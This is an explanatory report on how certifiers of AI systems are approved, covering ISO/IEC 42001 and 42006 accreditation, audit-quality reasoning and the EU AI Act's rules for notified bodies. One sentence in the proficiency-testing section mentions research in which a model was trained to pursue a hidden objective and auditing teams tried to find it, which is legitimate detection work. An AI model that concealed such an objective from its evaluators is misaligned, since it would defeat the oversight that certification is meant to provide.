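# What licensing criteria for AI evaluators actually test for

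## Who approves AI certifiers, and what an approval can test

AI certification means examining an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, and reporting whether it meets stated requirements. A developer can do this for itself, but buyers, insurers and regulators often want the report from an outsider. This section uses "certifier" for all such outsiders, including auditors, evaluators, testing laboratories, assurance providers and certification bodies. Their work is a branch of conformity assessment, which covers such checks on any product, system or organisation and was an established trade long before AI.

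People who cannot judge an AI system usually cannot judge its certifier either. Shea Brown, founder of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". In response, governments and accreditation bodies have begun deciding who may certify AI. Their criteria can test for honesty, technical competence or financial solvency, and a certifier can have any one of these without the others.

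### The chain of approval

Toaster certification shows how product certifiers are usually approved. The manufacturer submits the toaster to a testing organisation such as Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests it against a published safety standard and allows the UL mark on the case if it passes. Another body has examined the testing organisation and confirmed that it is fit to run such tests, but the shopper sees only the UL mark.

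The same chain already exists for AI developers. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, announced that it had received accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* names the certifier as Schellman Compliance. "Accredited" means that an accreditation body has approved the certifier. Another certifier, BSI (2026), has accreditation for the same standard from three such bodies: ANAB in North America, UKAS in Britain and the Raad voor Accreditatie in the Netherlands.

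Accreditation bodies also check one another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025) describes regional groups that support these peer evaluations. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the organisation of that name took over the international roles of IAF and its counterpart for laboratories in January 2026. In *Peer evaluator*, IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, says that evaluators read documents, watch the accreditation body's staff carry out an on-site assessment, and review how the body reached its decisions.

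The chain of approval therefore ends with peers reviewing one another, and it is unclear how much assurance this provides. Toh's thesis on the history of audit quality, *The Changing Constellations*, describes the congressional hearings of the mid-1980s, when American accountants reviewed each other's firms. Critics complained that the reviewers had found little fault with their colleagues' work while the press kept reporting bad audits.

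Approval can take several legal forms. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier meets a standard for certifiers. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), an international standards vocabulary, defines it as a demonstration that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. An accreditation body may draw its authority from government, contracts or market acceptance, so accreditation alone does not necessarily give anyone a legal right. In notification, a procedure under EU law, a member state designates a certifier to assess products under a particular EU act and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The certifier then becomes a "notified body". A licence is a public authority's permission to do work that would otherwise be illegal for the applicant. Registration is entry on an official list and may require only a form and a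 fee. Governments also combine these forms. A government that requires accreditation for a licence adopts the accreditation body's criteria, whatever they test.

The vocabulary also sorts certifiers by their relation to the client. A first party is the provider of the thing under assessment, a second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO/IEC still classes an outside firm's work as first-party if the firm acts for the provider and under its control, so consultants who attack a model to find its weaknesses under the developer's direction are doing first-party testing.

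### Management systems and models

The scope of an approval matters a good deal for AI. ISO/IEC (2017), the standard for accreditation bodies, lists testing, inspection, management system certification and product certification as separate activities. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its business. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so Anthropic's certificate covers how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates risks. It does not provide test results for any Claude model.

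Product certifiers work to a different standard (ISO/IEC, 2012), and testing a model takes different skills from auditing a company. An auditor of management systems reads policies, interviews staff and samples records, while a model tester must choose or build the tests, run them and judge what the outputs mean. In Fathom's essay, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that people say "AI audit" for both a governance audit and a check for unintended bias, which he considers fundamentally different jobs. Accreditation for auditing management systems is therefore weak evidence that a certifier can find dangerous behaviour in a model.

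### Honesty, competence and solvency

An honest certifier reports what it found even when the client would prefer otherwise. A competent certifier can find the faults in a system. A solvent certifier can pay claims and stay in business, which it can show with a bond, insurance, reserves or accounts. Certification is reliable when faulty systems rarely pass and sound ones rarely fail.

Rules seldom test honesty directly because it is hard to check. A dishonest certifier mostly keeps quiet about faults, and a reader of the finished report cannot tell a fault the certifier hid from one it missed. A new applicant may have no reports to examine, and every applicant will promise to be truthful. Shareholdings, former jobs and consulting contracts do leave records, so rule-makers use independence, the absence of ties that would reward a false report, as a stand-in for honesty. The ISO/IEC vocabulary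 distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from somebody else's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. Impartiality is closer to honesty but harder to look up.

Checking a certifier for ties to its client is an incomplete stand-in for checking whether it reports truthfully, partly because it overlooks the fee. POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie*, from a watchdog group that wants the system changed, argues that audit firms cannot be independent of companies that choose them, pay them and can fire them. The accounting profession's own Cohen Commission called complete independence a practical impossibility in 1978 for this reason, according to a document published by the SEC (2000), the American securities regulator. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reports commenters'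 similar concern that clients can "capture" AI auditors who satisfy every formal rule. A certifier with no shares in its client and no second contract may still fear losing next year's engagement, and a certifier that has such a tie may still report truthfully.

Strict independence rules can also make certifiers less competent. NTIA notes that there may not be enough people who can evaluate AI and also meet the most rigorous independence requirements. Many people with the relevant skills work for AI companies or have worked with them, so a rule that excludes all of them may leave certifiers who are independent but less able to find problems. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how honesty and competence combine.

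### DeAngelo's definition

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo supplied a way to combine them. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula:

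P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

P(discover) is the auditor's competence, and P(report, given discovery) is its honesty. DeAngelo, whom Toh quotes, called the second a measure of the auditor's independence, meaning how the auditor behaves after finding a fault. A licensing rule that demands independence is usually about the auditor's ties instead. The phrase "market's estimate" also matters because buyers can be wrong about an auditor, and only the true probability determines how many faults get through.

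Auditors have been accused of failing on both counts. Rajgopal and colleagues collected the allegations in 141 enforcement releases and 153 class-action lawsuits over American audits. Auditors were accused of failing to gather sufficient competent evidence in 200 cases, failing to express an appropriate opinion in 156, and lacking independence from the client in 122. Most of these cases ended in settlements, so the figures are counts of what regulators and lawyers alleged, and a single case often contained several allegations.

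This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Of 100 AI systems, 20 are faulty. A certifier detects 90% of the faults but reports only 30% of those it detects. It therefore reports 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the faulty systems, or about 5 of the 20. It fails to detect 2 and knowingly passes the other 12 or 13. The table shows how these results change when either rate changes, assuming every sound system passes.

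| Faults detected | Detected faults reported | Faulty systems caught, of 20 | Faulty share of systems that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 5.4 | 15.4% |
| 100% | 30% | 6.0 | 14.9% |
| 90% | 60% | 10.8 | 10.3% |
| 90% | 100% | 18.0 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 90% | 5.4 | 15.4% |

Perfect detection would barely help this certifier, because it would not report most of the extra faults it found. Doubling the share of detected faults it reports would double the number it catches. An extra percentage point of honesty or competence raises the share of faults caught in proportion to the level of the other, so here a point of honesty adds 0.9 of a point and a point of competence adds 0.3. The certifier in the last row is honest but not very able. It also catches 5.4 systems, but full honesty would raise that only to 6, while perfect detection would raise it to 18. A licence does the most good when it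 screens for whichever property the applicants lack, so somebody has to find out which that is.

The formula doesn't count false alarms, so a certifier that failed all 100 systems would get a perfect score for catching every faulty one, even though it had wrongly failed 80 sound systems. Counting correct verdicts instead would give a high score to a certifier that passed every system without examining it. That certifier would be right 80 times out of 100, compared with about 85 for the one in the first row, and 98 times if only 2 of the systems were faulty.

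Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, discuss this problem using the example of an auditor who does no work and is right because serious misstatements are rare. They still defend accuracy as the measure. They argue that such an auditor would eventually miss a real misstatement, and that the error rate across a whole market can be estimated because companies have to correct their published accounts when errors come to light. This is a fair answer for a large market where errors are discovered, but it works less well for a single certifier with a handful of clients, or for faults that nobody discovers.

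### Where solvency fits

DeAngelo's formula does not include solvency. If the certifier in the first row buys a large insurance policy and changes nothing else, it still catches 5.4 of the 20. Solvency can make certification more reliable only by changing behaviour. A certifier that stands to lose its own money may look harder or report more, an insurer may refuse to cover careless work, and a firm with healthy reserves can better afford to lose a client. These are guesses about incentives, and each needs to be checked against evidence.

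Money can also compensate people harmed by a wrongly certified system, but a bond or insurance policy helps them only where a law or contract makes the certifier liable. The ISO/IEC vocabulary notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. Fathom says it is almost entirely unresolved who pays when an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm.

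### Four levels of proof

Two rules can name the same criterion and differ greatly in how anyone checks it. Four levels of proof cover most of the range:

- Declared: the applicant states that it meets the criterion, for instance by signing that it has no conflicts of interest.
- Documented: the applicant hands over papers, such as diplomas, written procedures, a share register or an insurance certificate.
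- Observed at work: an assessor watches the certifier carry out an actual audit or test.
- Compared with a known true result: somebody who has the right answer, or obtains it separately, sets the certifier's answer beside it.

Approvers can easily demand documents, but they can also expect too much of them. Toh describes the quality-control standard that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued for audit firms in 1974. All nine of its elements called for firms to establish policies and procedures, on the unstated assumption that having them would improve audits. Documents may prove even less about competence in AI. In Fathom's essay, Brown remarks that evaluators' online profiles "sound amazing" but don't show whether the people have ever done the work.

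Observation shows whether the staff can do the job, but it is a poor test of honesty because few people hide a fault while an assessor is in the room. Proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and an organiser compares their answers with a reference value, have the same limit. A laboratory that knows it is being tested and has no client to please has every reason to report what it finds, so the result is evidence of P(discover) but shows very little about P(report, given discovery).

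A back-check tests both competence and honesty by repeating a measurement the certifier has already made for a client. It checks whether the certifier's report was accurate under ordinary commercial pressure, although a discrepancy does not by itself show whether the certifier missed the fault or hid it. It also requires finished work, which a first-time applicant cannot supply.

People whose job includes choosing auditors seem to value a record of accuracy when they can get one. Doxey and colleagues asked 17 members of company audit committees to make 12 choices each between pairs of hypothetical audit teams. The teams' past accuracy explained more of the choices than the partner's experience, the record in regulators' inspections or the firm's quality controls. Only good communication explained nearly as much. The researchers could state each team's accuracy because the teams were hypothetical,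 but a licensing authority would have to measure it.

Solvency is the exception to most of this. An authentic bond or insurance policy is almost the same thing as the solvency it proves, so an authority can mostly verify solvency from documents. It is the easiest property to verify at licensing, and the only one that DeAngelo's formula leaves out.

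## What ISO accreditation requires of AI certification bodies

To be accredited to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, a certifier has to meet two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, from quality control to road traffic safety, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) applies to certifiers of AI management systems. Together they require evidence of independence, competence and solvency. Most of that evidence is documentary and some comes from watching auditors at work, but neither standard requires anyone to compare a certifier's verdicts with a known true result.

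BSI (2025) announced the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It cited a shortage of qualified auditors and the hundreds of British firms that offer AI assurance, many of which also develop AI. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it gains if buyers prefer accredited certifiers, though that doesn't make its complaint wrong.

### How the standards fit together

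| Standard | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB and UKAS |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems, on top of 17021-1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI and want a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |

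The first four rows form the chain behind an AI management certificate. The requirements listed in ANAB's applicant guide, *ISO/IEC 42001*, include ISO/IEC 42006, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard itself, ANAB's general requirements for certifiers and its Accreditation Rule 59. Certifiers mostly seek this accreditation because customers want it, although EU law also makes some use of accreditation.

Product certifiers must meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and those that run their own tests must also meet the relevant parts of the laboratory standard. ISO lets product certifiers take account of a client's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks, but they still have to evaluate the product.

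### Impartiality and conflicts of interest

ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that clients pay the certifiers who judge them, and calls this a potential threat to impartiality. It lists four kinds of threat: self-interest, reviewing one's own work, trusting familiar people too much, and intimidation, such as a threat of replacement. But it lists them under "principles", which assessors cannot enforce as requirements.

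The binding requirements appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the form that India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses to check applicants' documents. A certifier must look for threats to its impartiality and record how it reduces each one, and its top management must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The certifier must also consult interested parties, such as clients, their customers or consumer groups, without letting one interest dominate. Some ties, such as ownership of the client, rule out certification, but the certifier judges many of the others itself.

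The strictest rules concern advice. A certifier may not offer management system consultancy, and it may not carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. If it has done internal audits for a company, or a related firm has advised that company, the recognised remedy is to wait two years before certifying it. Staff who advised a client normally do not take part in its audits for the same period. For ISO/IEC 42001 clients, ISO specifically rules out consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also forbids certifiers to relabel an internal audit as an "inspection" or "assessment". An auditor may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. Certifiers may not outsource audits to another organisation, though they may hire individual outside auditors who disclose their ties.

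These rules cover a certifier's other business with its client, but not the audit fee. Neither standard caps the share of income that a certifier may earn from one client, or requires clients to change certifier after some years. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does require somebody outside the audit team to make the final certification decision, which helps if one auditor has grown too friendly with the client, but helps less if the whole firm wants to keep the client. The decision-maker also relies heavily on the audit team's report, so they may not notice a fault that the team left out.

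Certifiers show their impartiality mostly through declarations and documents. Staff must disclose any conflicts they know of, and the certifier must keep records of what it did about them. ACCREDIA (2016), Italy's accreditation body, tried to make assessors more consistent by giving them a table of example conflicts, with ways to investigate each one and a judgement on whether it is acceptable. The first entry is the client's fee. ACCREDIA (2019) approved a later version for use in both assessments and surveillance visits, and it took effect in June 2020.

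### Liability and financing

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets two requirements for a certifier's finances, each with a different purpose. Clause 5.3.1 requires the certifier to show that it has insurance, reserves or something similar to cover liabilities from its work. Clause 5.3.2 is meant to protect impartiality. It requires the certifier to examine its finances and sources of income, and to show that commercial or financial pressure does not compromise its judgement. A certifier could satisfy either clause and fail the other. For example, a well-insured certifier might depend so heavily on one client that it cannot show its judgement is free from financial pressure.

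ISO/IEC 42006 strengthens only the part on claims. The certifier needs insurance or an alternative mechanism that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to the annual revenue of the clients it audits. The clause contains no formula or minimum sum. Revenue is a rough guide to possible harm, since a company with few sales could still release a dangerous system. A note partly allows for this by adding that the nature of the clients and their AI systems affects how much damage the certifier may have to pay for.

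In the same note, ISO excludes product liability from the cover and limits it to damage from breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. The cover would not necessarily help someone injured by a certified company's model.

Product certifiers face a vaguer requirement, that they have the "financial stability and resources" their operations need. In *Question 38.5 ISO/IEC 17065:2012, 4.3.2 Responsibility and funding* (2019), European Accreditation, the regional association of accreditation bodies, replied that no specific criteria exist for checking this and that assessors are not expected to be financial auditors. A certifier should produce objective evidence that it can fund its work through its three-year contracts, and its own assurance that it has no unpaid wages, taxes or rent is not enough. One bad year is not necessarily a problem, but continuing losses may tempt a certifier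 to compromise its impartiality. The purpose is to keep the certifier working competently and impartially, and the answer does not mention money for claimants.

### Competence of auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves each certifier to define what its staff must know and to check that they know it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds minimum qualifications for every auditor:

- professional education or training at university level
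- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, with a year or more of AI-related experience
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- ten audit days, or three management system audits, in the past five years

ISO does not define which work counts as related to AI, and the earlier audits can be of quality or information security systems. Someone new to AI auditing could therefore qualify with one year of loosely relevant experience. The certifier must also show that its auditors hold recognised qualifications in AI management systems, and this requirement has created a market for those qualifications. For example, TRECCERT, which certifies individuals, advertises ANAB accreditation for its ISO/IEC 42001 credentials.

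The members of an audit team must collectively understand machine learning, data quality, bias, and risk and impact assessment. They must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. This last skill comes closest to finding faults. The lists of required skills do not include designing or running tests on a model.

Audit team leaders need experience in audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed when the standard came out, so for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits may count instead. The person who makes the final decision on a certificate needs no AI experience if another employee who has it reviews the audit report.

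An assessor can check all these credentials from documents. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires a competent evaluator to watch new auditors conduct an audit, and the certifier must then evaluate them on site from time to time. Watching auditors work provides better evidence of competence than a diploma, although the evaluator will often be a colleague.

### Audit time and access

The standards also regulate audit time, because even an able auditor will miss a lot in a short audit. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier determines how long each audit should take. It must consider factors such as the client's size and complexity, the risks of its products and the results of earlier audits, and it must record its reasons. For AI management systems, an annex to ISO/IEC 42006 prescribes the calculation. The audit team can divide the time among its members but cannot reduce the total, and it needs extra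 time to follow up each failure to meet a requirement.

A fixed minimum audit time makes it harder for certifiers to compete by offering cheap, hurried audits, but it cannot ensure that auditors use the time well. An assessor can verify the calculation from the file, which documents the hours but shows little about what the auditors did in them.

Auditors need access to information as well as time. Before an audit, the certifier must ask the client which information it intends to withhold as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that material, ISO requires it to tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead. The certifier makes this judgement itself, and it loses the fee if it refuses.

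### What an accreditation assessor does

An assessor usually begins with a document review. On NABCB's form, the applicant writes beside each clause which of its documents covers it. The assessor then marks the clause "yes" or "no" and adds comments. A "yes" at this stage means the applicant has a suitable procedure; assessors check at later stages whether anyone follows it.

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes those stages. In an office assessment, ANAB's assessors check whether the certifier has put its procedures into practice, and they can do some or all of this remotely. They can compare the written procedures with the client files that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires, which contain audit reports, complaints and the reasons for each decision.

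In a witnessed audit, ANAB's team watches the certifier's team audit a real client from beginning to end. ANAB sends as many assessors as the certifier sends auditors, not counting technical experts, and its lead assessor selects the audits to witness. If a client refuses to be observed, the certifier must remove ANAB's symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate. Other ANAB-accredited certifiers may not issue an accredited certificate to a client that switches to avoid being watched.

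The auditors know they are being observed, since the certifier and client agree in advance to have observers present. The assessors judge whether the audit team is competent and follows its programme, but they do not do a second, independent audit to find what the team missed.

Accreditation bodies continue to monitor certifiers after accrediting them. ANAB assesses a certifier's office and witnesses its audits at least once a year, in a cycle of up to five years that ends with a fuller reassessment. Malaysia's accreditation body, JSM (2020), describes a typical cycle of three years and bases the length of its assessments partly on how many certificates the certifier has issued. If a certifier has hundreds of clients, its accreditation body will still see only a small fraction of its audits.

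The table gives the usual level of proof for each criterion.

| Criterion | Property it bears on | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have no conflicts of interest | Independence | Declared, then documented |
| No consultancy, or internal audits for certified clients | Independence | Documented |
| Somebody outside the audit team decides | Independence | Documented |
| Income and finances do not sway decisions | Independence | Documented |
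| Insurance, reserves or similar cover | Solvency | Documented |
| Education, work experience and training | Competence | Documented |
| Ability to conduct an audit | Competence | Observed at work |
| Enough audit time | Competence | Documented |

### Proficiency tests for laboratories

Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 face a stronger check. They must compare their performance with that of other laboratories where this is possible and appropriate, usually through a proficiency test. An organiser sends each laboratory a near-identical sample, such as a bottle of water containing lead. The laboratory measures the sample and reports a result without knowing the answer.

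The organiser needs a reference value to judge the results. It may know how much lead it put in, have a specialist laboratory measure the samples, or use the participants' consensus. Consensus is the weakest choice because most of the laboratories could share the same error. A common score is:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / standard deviation set for the test

Suppose the reference value is 10.0 micrograms per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 10.8 has a z-score of 1.6, and one that reports 12.0 has a z-score of 4. By convention, scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, scores above 3 or below −3 are unsatisfactory, and the rest are a warning.

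A similar test for AI evaluators would need a model with a known fault, and a few experiments have come close. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. Government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore had earlier compared their methods by running shared tests on one model, but without a reference value they could not tell whose results were right. Neither exercise was a condition of accreditation. It is unclear whether any accredited AI testing laboratory has to pass such a test. ISO/IEC 17025 would not by itself guarantee it, because laboratories must compare results only when a suitable comparison is available. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 have no duty to compare results.

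### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

According to ISO, certifying a management system demonstrates that the system meets the standard, that it can achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. For an AI management system, auditors also check that the organisation has identified the controls its risk assessment makes necessary. The organisation therefore has considerable influence over what the auditors measure it against.

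Suppose a developer's procedures require it to test whether each model can help with cyberattacks before release. The auditors can check that staff ran the test, recorded the result and got approval from the right person. They do not have to repeat the test or judge whether a better one would have found more. They therefore have a fair chance of catching a developer that ignores its own procedures, but a developer could release a dangerous model and still keep its certificate if it had followed a weak procedure.

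Certifiers' own descriptions can give a different impression. LRQA promises "functional testing" in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, but the testing covers documentation, controls, committees, risk assessments and complaint handling. BSI called ISO/IEC 42006 a standard for "AI system certification", which readers could easily take to mean certification of the AI itself.

Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and a client may not put the certification mark on a product. ISO adds that auditors examine only a sample of a client's activities, so certification does not guarantee complete conformity. Certificates normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two. A client can release several models between audits, but it must tell its certifier about major changes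 to its management system.

### How many certifiers hold accreditation

At least six certifiers have ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* claims that Schellman's was the first, and DQS (2026) and BSI announced theirs in February and March 2026. ControlCase, Perry Johnson Registrars and Sensiba have also announced theirs. The worldwide total is probably much higher, since UKAS, the Raad voor Accreditatie and NABCB also accredit certifiers for this standard or accept applications.

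ANAB's record of management system withdrawals from January 2020 to July 2026 has 78 entries, and none mentions ISO/IEC 42001. However, some certifiers gave up their entire accreditation, which might have included that standard. ANAB lists suspensions, which are temporary, separately. While suspended, a certifier may not issue new accredited certificates for the standard in question.

ANAB labels 72 of the 78 withdrawals voluntary, including those that followed a takeover. Three of the other six happened because a certification programme ended, and one because ANAB left Russia. ANAB attributes only one withdrawal to a failure to meet requirements, that of a certifier called Graybie in 2023, which it labels "Financial/Nonconforming". Accredited certifiers may rarely fall far short of the requirements, but it is also possible that those in trouble leave before ANAB removes them, or that ANAB's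 assessments seldom uncover serious failings.

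## What the European Union requires of notified bodies

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are usually optional, but from December 2027 the European Union's AI Act will require a notified body to assess some AI systems before they go on the market. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended it.

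The twelve paragraphs of Article 31 of the Act set out the requirements for notified bodies. Most concern independence or competence, and one concerns insurance. An applicant may use documents alone to prove that it meets the requirements, though accreditation shortens the wait for approval.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

The Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells them or puts them to use. Article 43 determines who does the assessment. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can often do it itself. The table follows the current wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

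| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards and prefers to assess the system itself |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions | As above, but a public authority acts as the notified body |
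| Systems used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider |
| Systems in products such as medical devices, lifts, toys and radio equipment | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will therefore assess its own product. The European Commission may later require that notified bodies assess such systems, but it must consider whether these bodies have enough capacity.

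The official standards for biometric systems are "harmonised standards", which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. They were still pending when *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules. Its four authors work for DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, but write in their own names. Until such standards exist, or the Commission issues its own specifications, providers of biometric systems cannot choose to assess their own systems.

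AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that most of these laws predate the AI Act and do not account for the risks that AI adds. They give the example of custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to this software. Vehicles, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery also fall outside the notified-body rules, because the EU regulates AI in them through separate laws.

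### What Article 31 screens for

The table goes through *Article 31* paragraph by paragraph, using the European Commission's official online copy. The Act does not prescribe a check for each requirement, so the last column gives the likely proof, based on the Act's application rules.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Property it bears on | Likely level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal personality under a member state's law | None directly, but it gives claimants somebody to sue | Documented |
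| 2 | Suitable organisation, quality management, resources, processes and cybersecurity | Competence | Documented |
| 3 | Structure and reporting lines that inspire confidence in the results | Competence and independence | Documented |
| 4 | Independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | Independence | Declared, then documented |
| 5 | No direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, and no conflicting consultancy | Independence | Declared, then documented |
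| 6 | Procedures that safeguard impartiality | Independence | Documented |
| 7 | Confidentiality | None | Documented |
| 8 | Procedures that allow for the provider's size and sector and the system's complexity | None | Documented |
| 9 | Liability insurance, unless the state bears the liability | Solvency | Documented |
| 10 | Professional integrity and competence in the field | Honesty and competence | Integrity declared, competence documented |
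| 11 | Enough permanently available staff who know the relevant AI, and the ability to judge subcontractors' work | Competence | Documented, or observed at work if accredited |
| 12 | Coordination with other notified bodies and knowledge of current standards | Competence | Documented |

The closest thing to an honesty requirement is paragraph 10, which requires the "highest degree of professional integrity" but gives no test for it. Screening for honesty therefore depends mostly on the independence rules in paragraphs 4 to 6.

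Article 31 requires a certifier to be independent of the provider's competitors, which matters because an assessor with ties to a rival might fail a sound system. A rule about ties to the client would not prevent that error. Read literally, paragraph 5 bars the certifier, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in any high-risk AI system, including those of companies they never assess, although paragraph 4 lets a certifier use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. This ban probably makes certifiers somewhat less competent. Article 31 also has no equivalent of ISO's two-year wait, so it is unclear how soon a former developer could become an assessor.

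As with ISO accreditation, the independence rules allow a provider to pay the notified body that assesses its system. A provider of biometric systems may also choose any notified body designated for the work.

The insurance must be "appropriate", but the Act sets no minimum sum. Claims can be large: thousands of women sued the notified body TÜV Rheinland over faulty PIP breast implants. A notified body needs no insurance if its member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessments itself. The requirement therefore seems meant to ensure that somebody can pay claims, and it does little to ensure that a careless notified body loses its own money.

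Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, Article 31 sets no minimum number of years, degrees or past audits as proof of competence. An authority could therefore demand evidence that applicants can find faults in AI systems, or it could accept a few CVs. Notified bodies may subcontract parts of an assessment if the provider agrees, but the subcontractor must also meet Article 31, and the notified body remains fully responsible for the work. A notified body with few testers could hire a laboratory, but it would still need staff who can judge whether the laboratory did the work well.

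Confidentiality supports competent work, since a provider is more likely to open its training data to an assessor who must keep it secret, but it is not evidence of any of the three properties. Assessors don't have to keep this information secret from their own country's notifying authority, so the authority can see material that is withheld from the public.

### How a certifier becomes a notified body

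A certifier applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is based. Under the European Commission's *Article 29*, it must describe the assessment activities, procedures and types of AI system for which it claims to be competent. It must also attach an accreditation certificate "where one exists". An applicant without one instead supplies all the documents the authority needs to verify that it complies with Article 31.

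Accreditation is therefore optional, but it has two advantages. If a certifier demonstrates that it meets the relevant harmonised standards for certifiers, the Act presumes that it meets the Article 31 requirements those standards cover. Accreditation also shortens the final stage, in which the Commission and the other member states can object to a certifier after the notifying authority tells them about it. They have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it is not.

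The longer period for unaccredited applicants makes sense because accreditation normally involves watching a certifier at work, which the AI Act does not require for these applicants, though an authority could insist on it. The other member states receive documentary evidence of such an applicant's competence and have good reason to read it, since a certificate from one country's notified body gives access to the market in all of them. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the states involved and the certifier, then decides whether the designation is justified. Otherwise the certifier may start work, and the Commission adds it to a public list.

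The Act applies some of the same tests to notifying authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 28*, a notifying authority may not sell certification or consultancy and must have no conflicts of interest with certifiers. The officials who assess an applicant may not make the final decision on it. The authority also needs enough staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law. A member state can leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. Germany plans to rely mostly on the authorities that already handle each type of product. For example, the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, already designates certifiers of radio equipment and will do the same for AI in that equipment, according to its *Notification*.

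### Monitoring and withdrawal

The notifying authority must keep monitoring the notified bodies it has designated, but the Act does not set a schedule. A notified body must hand over its files on request, including documents from its clients. The authority could use these files to repeat part of an assessment as a back-check, but the Act does not require it to. Under medical device law, which is more demanding, joint teams of national and EU assessors inspect notified bodies.

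Notified bodies must tell the notifying authority which certificates they issue, refuse, suspend or withdraw. They must also tell one another about refusals and withdrawals. This makes it harder for a provider refused by a strict body to apply to a lenient one without disclosing the refusal. However, these reports cannot identify a provider that chose the lenient body from the start.

If an authority has reason to think that a notified body no longer meets Article 31 or is neglecting its duties, it must investigate without delay. It then restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The notified body has ten days to inform its clients, and the authority has three months to report on the affected certificates. The authority must also require the notified body to suspend or withdraw any certificates that should not have been issued. Other certificates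 can stay valid for nine months, or sometimes longer, if the provider's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The Commission can also investigate, and it can withdraw a designation itself if the member state fails to act.

The Act also requires a certifier that plans to close to give at least a year's notice. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it closes if another notified body takes over. A certifier that goes bankrupt might give no notice, and Article 31 does not explicitly require financial reserves, which would make bankruptcy less likely.

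### How the procedure changes the skills a certifier needs

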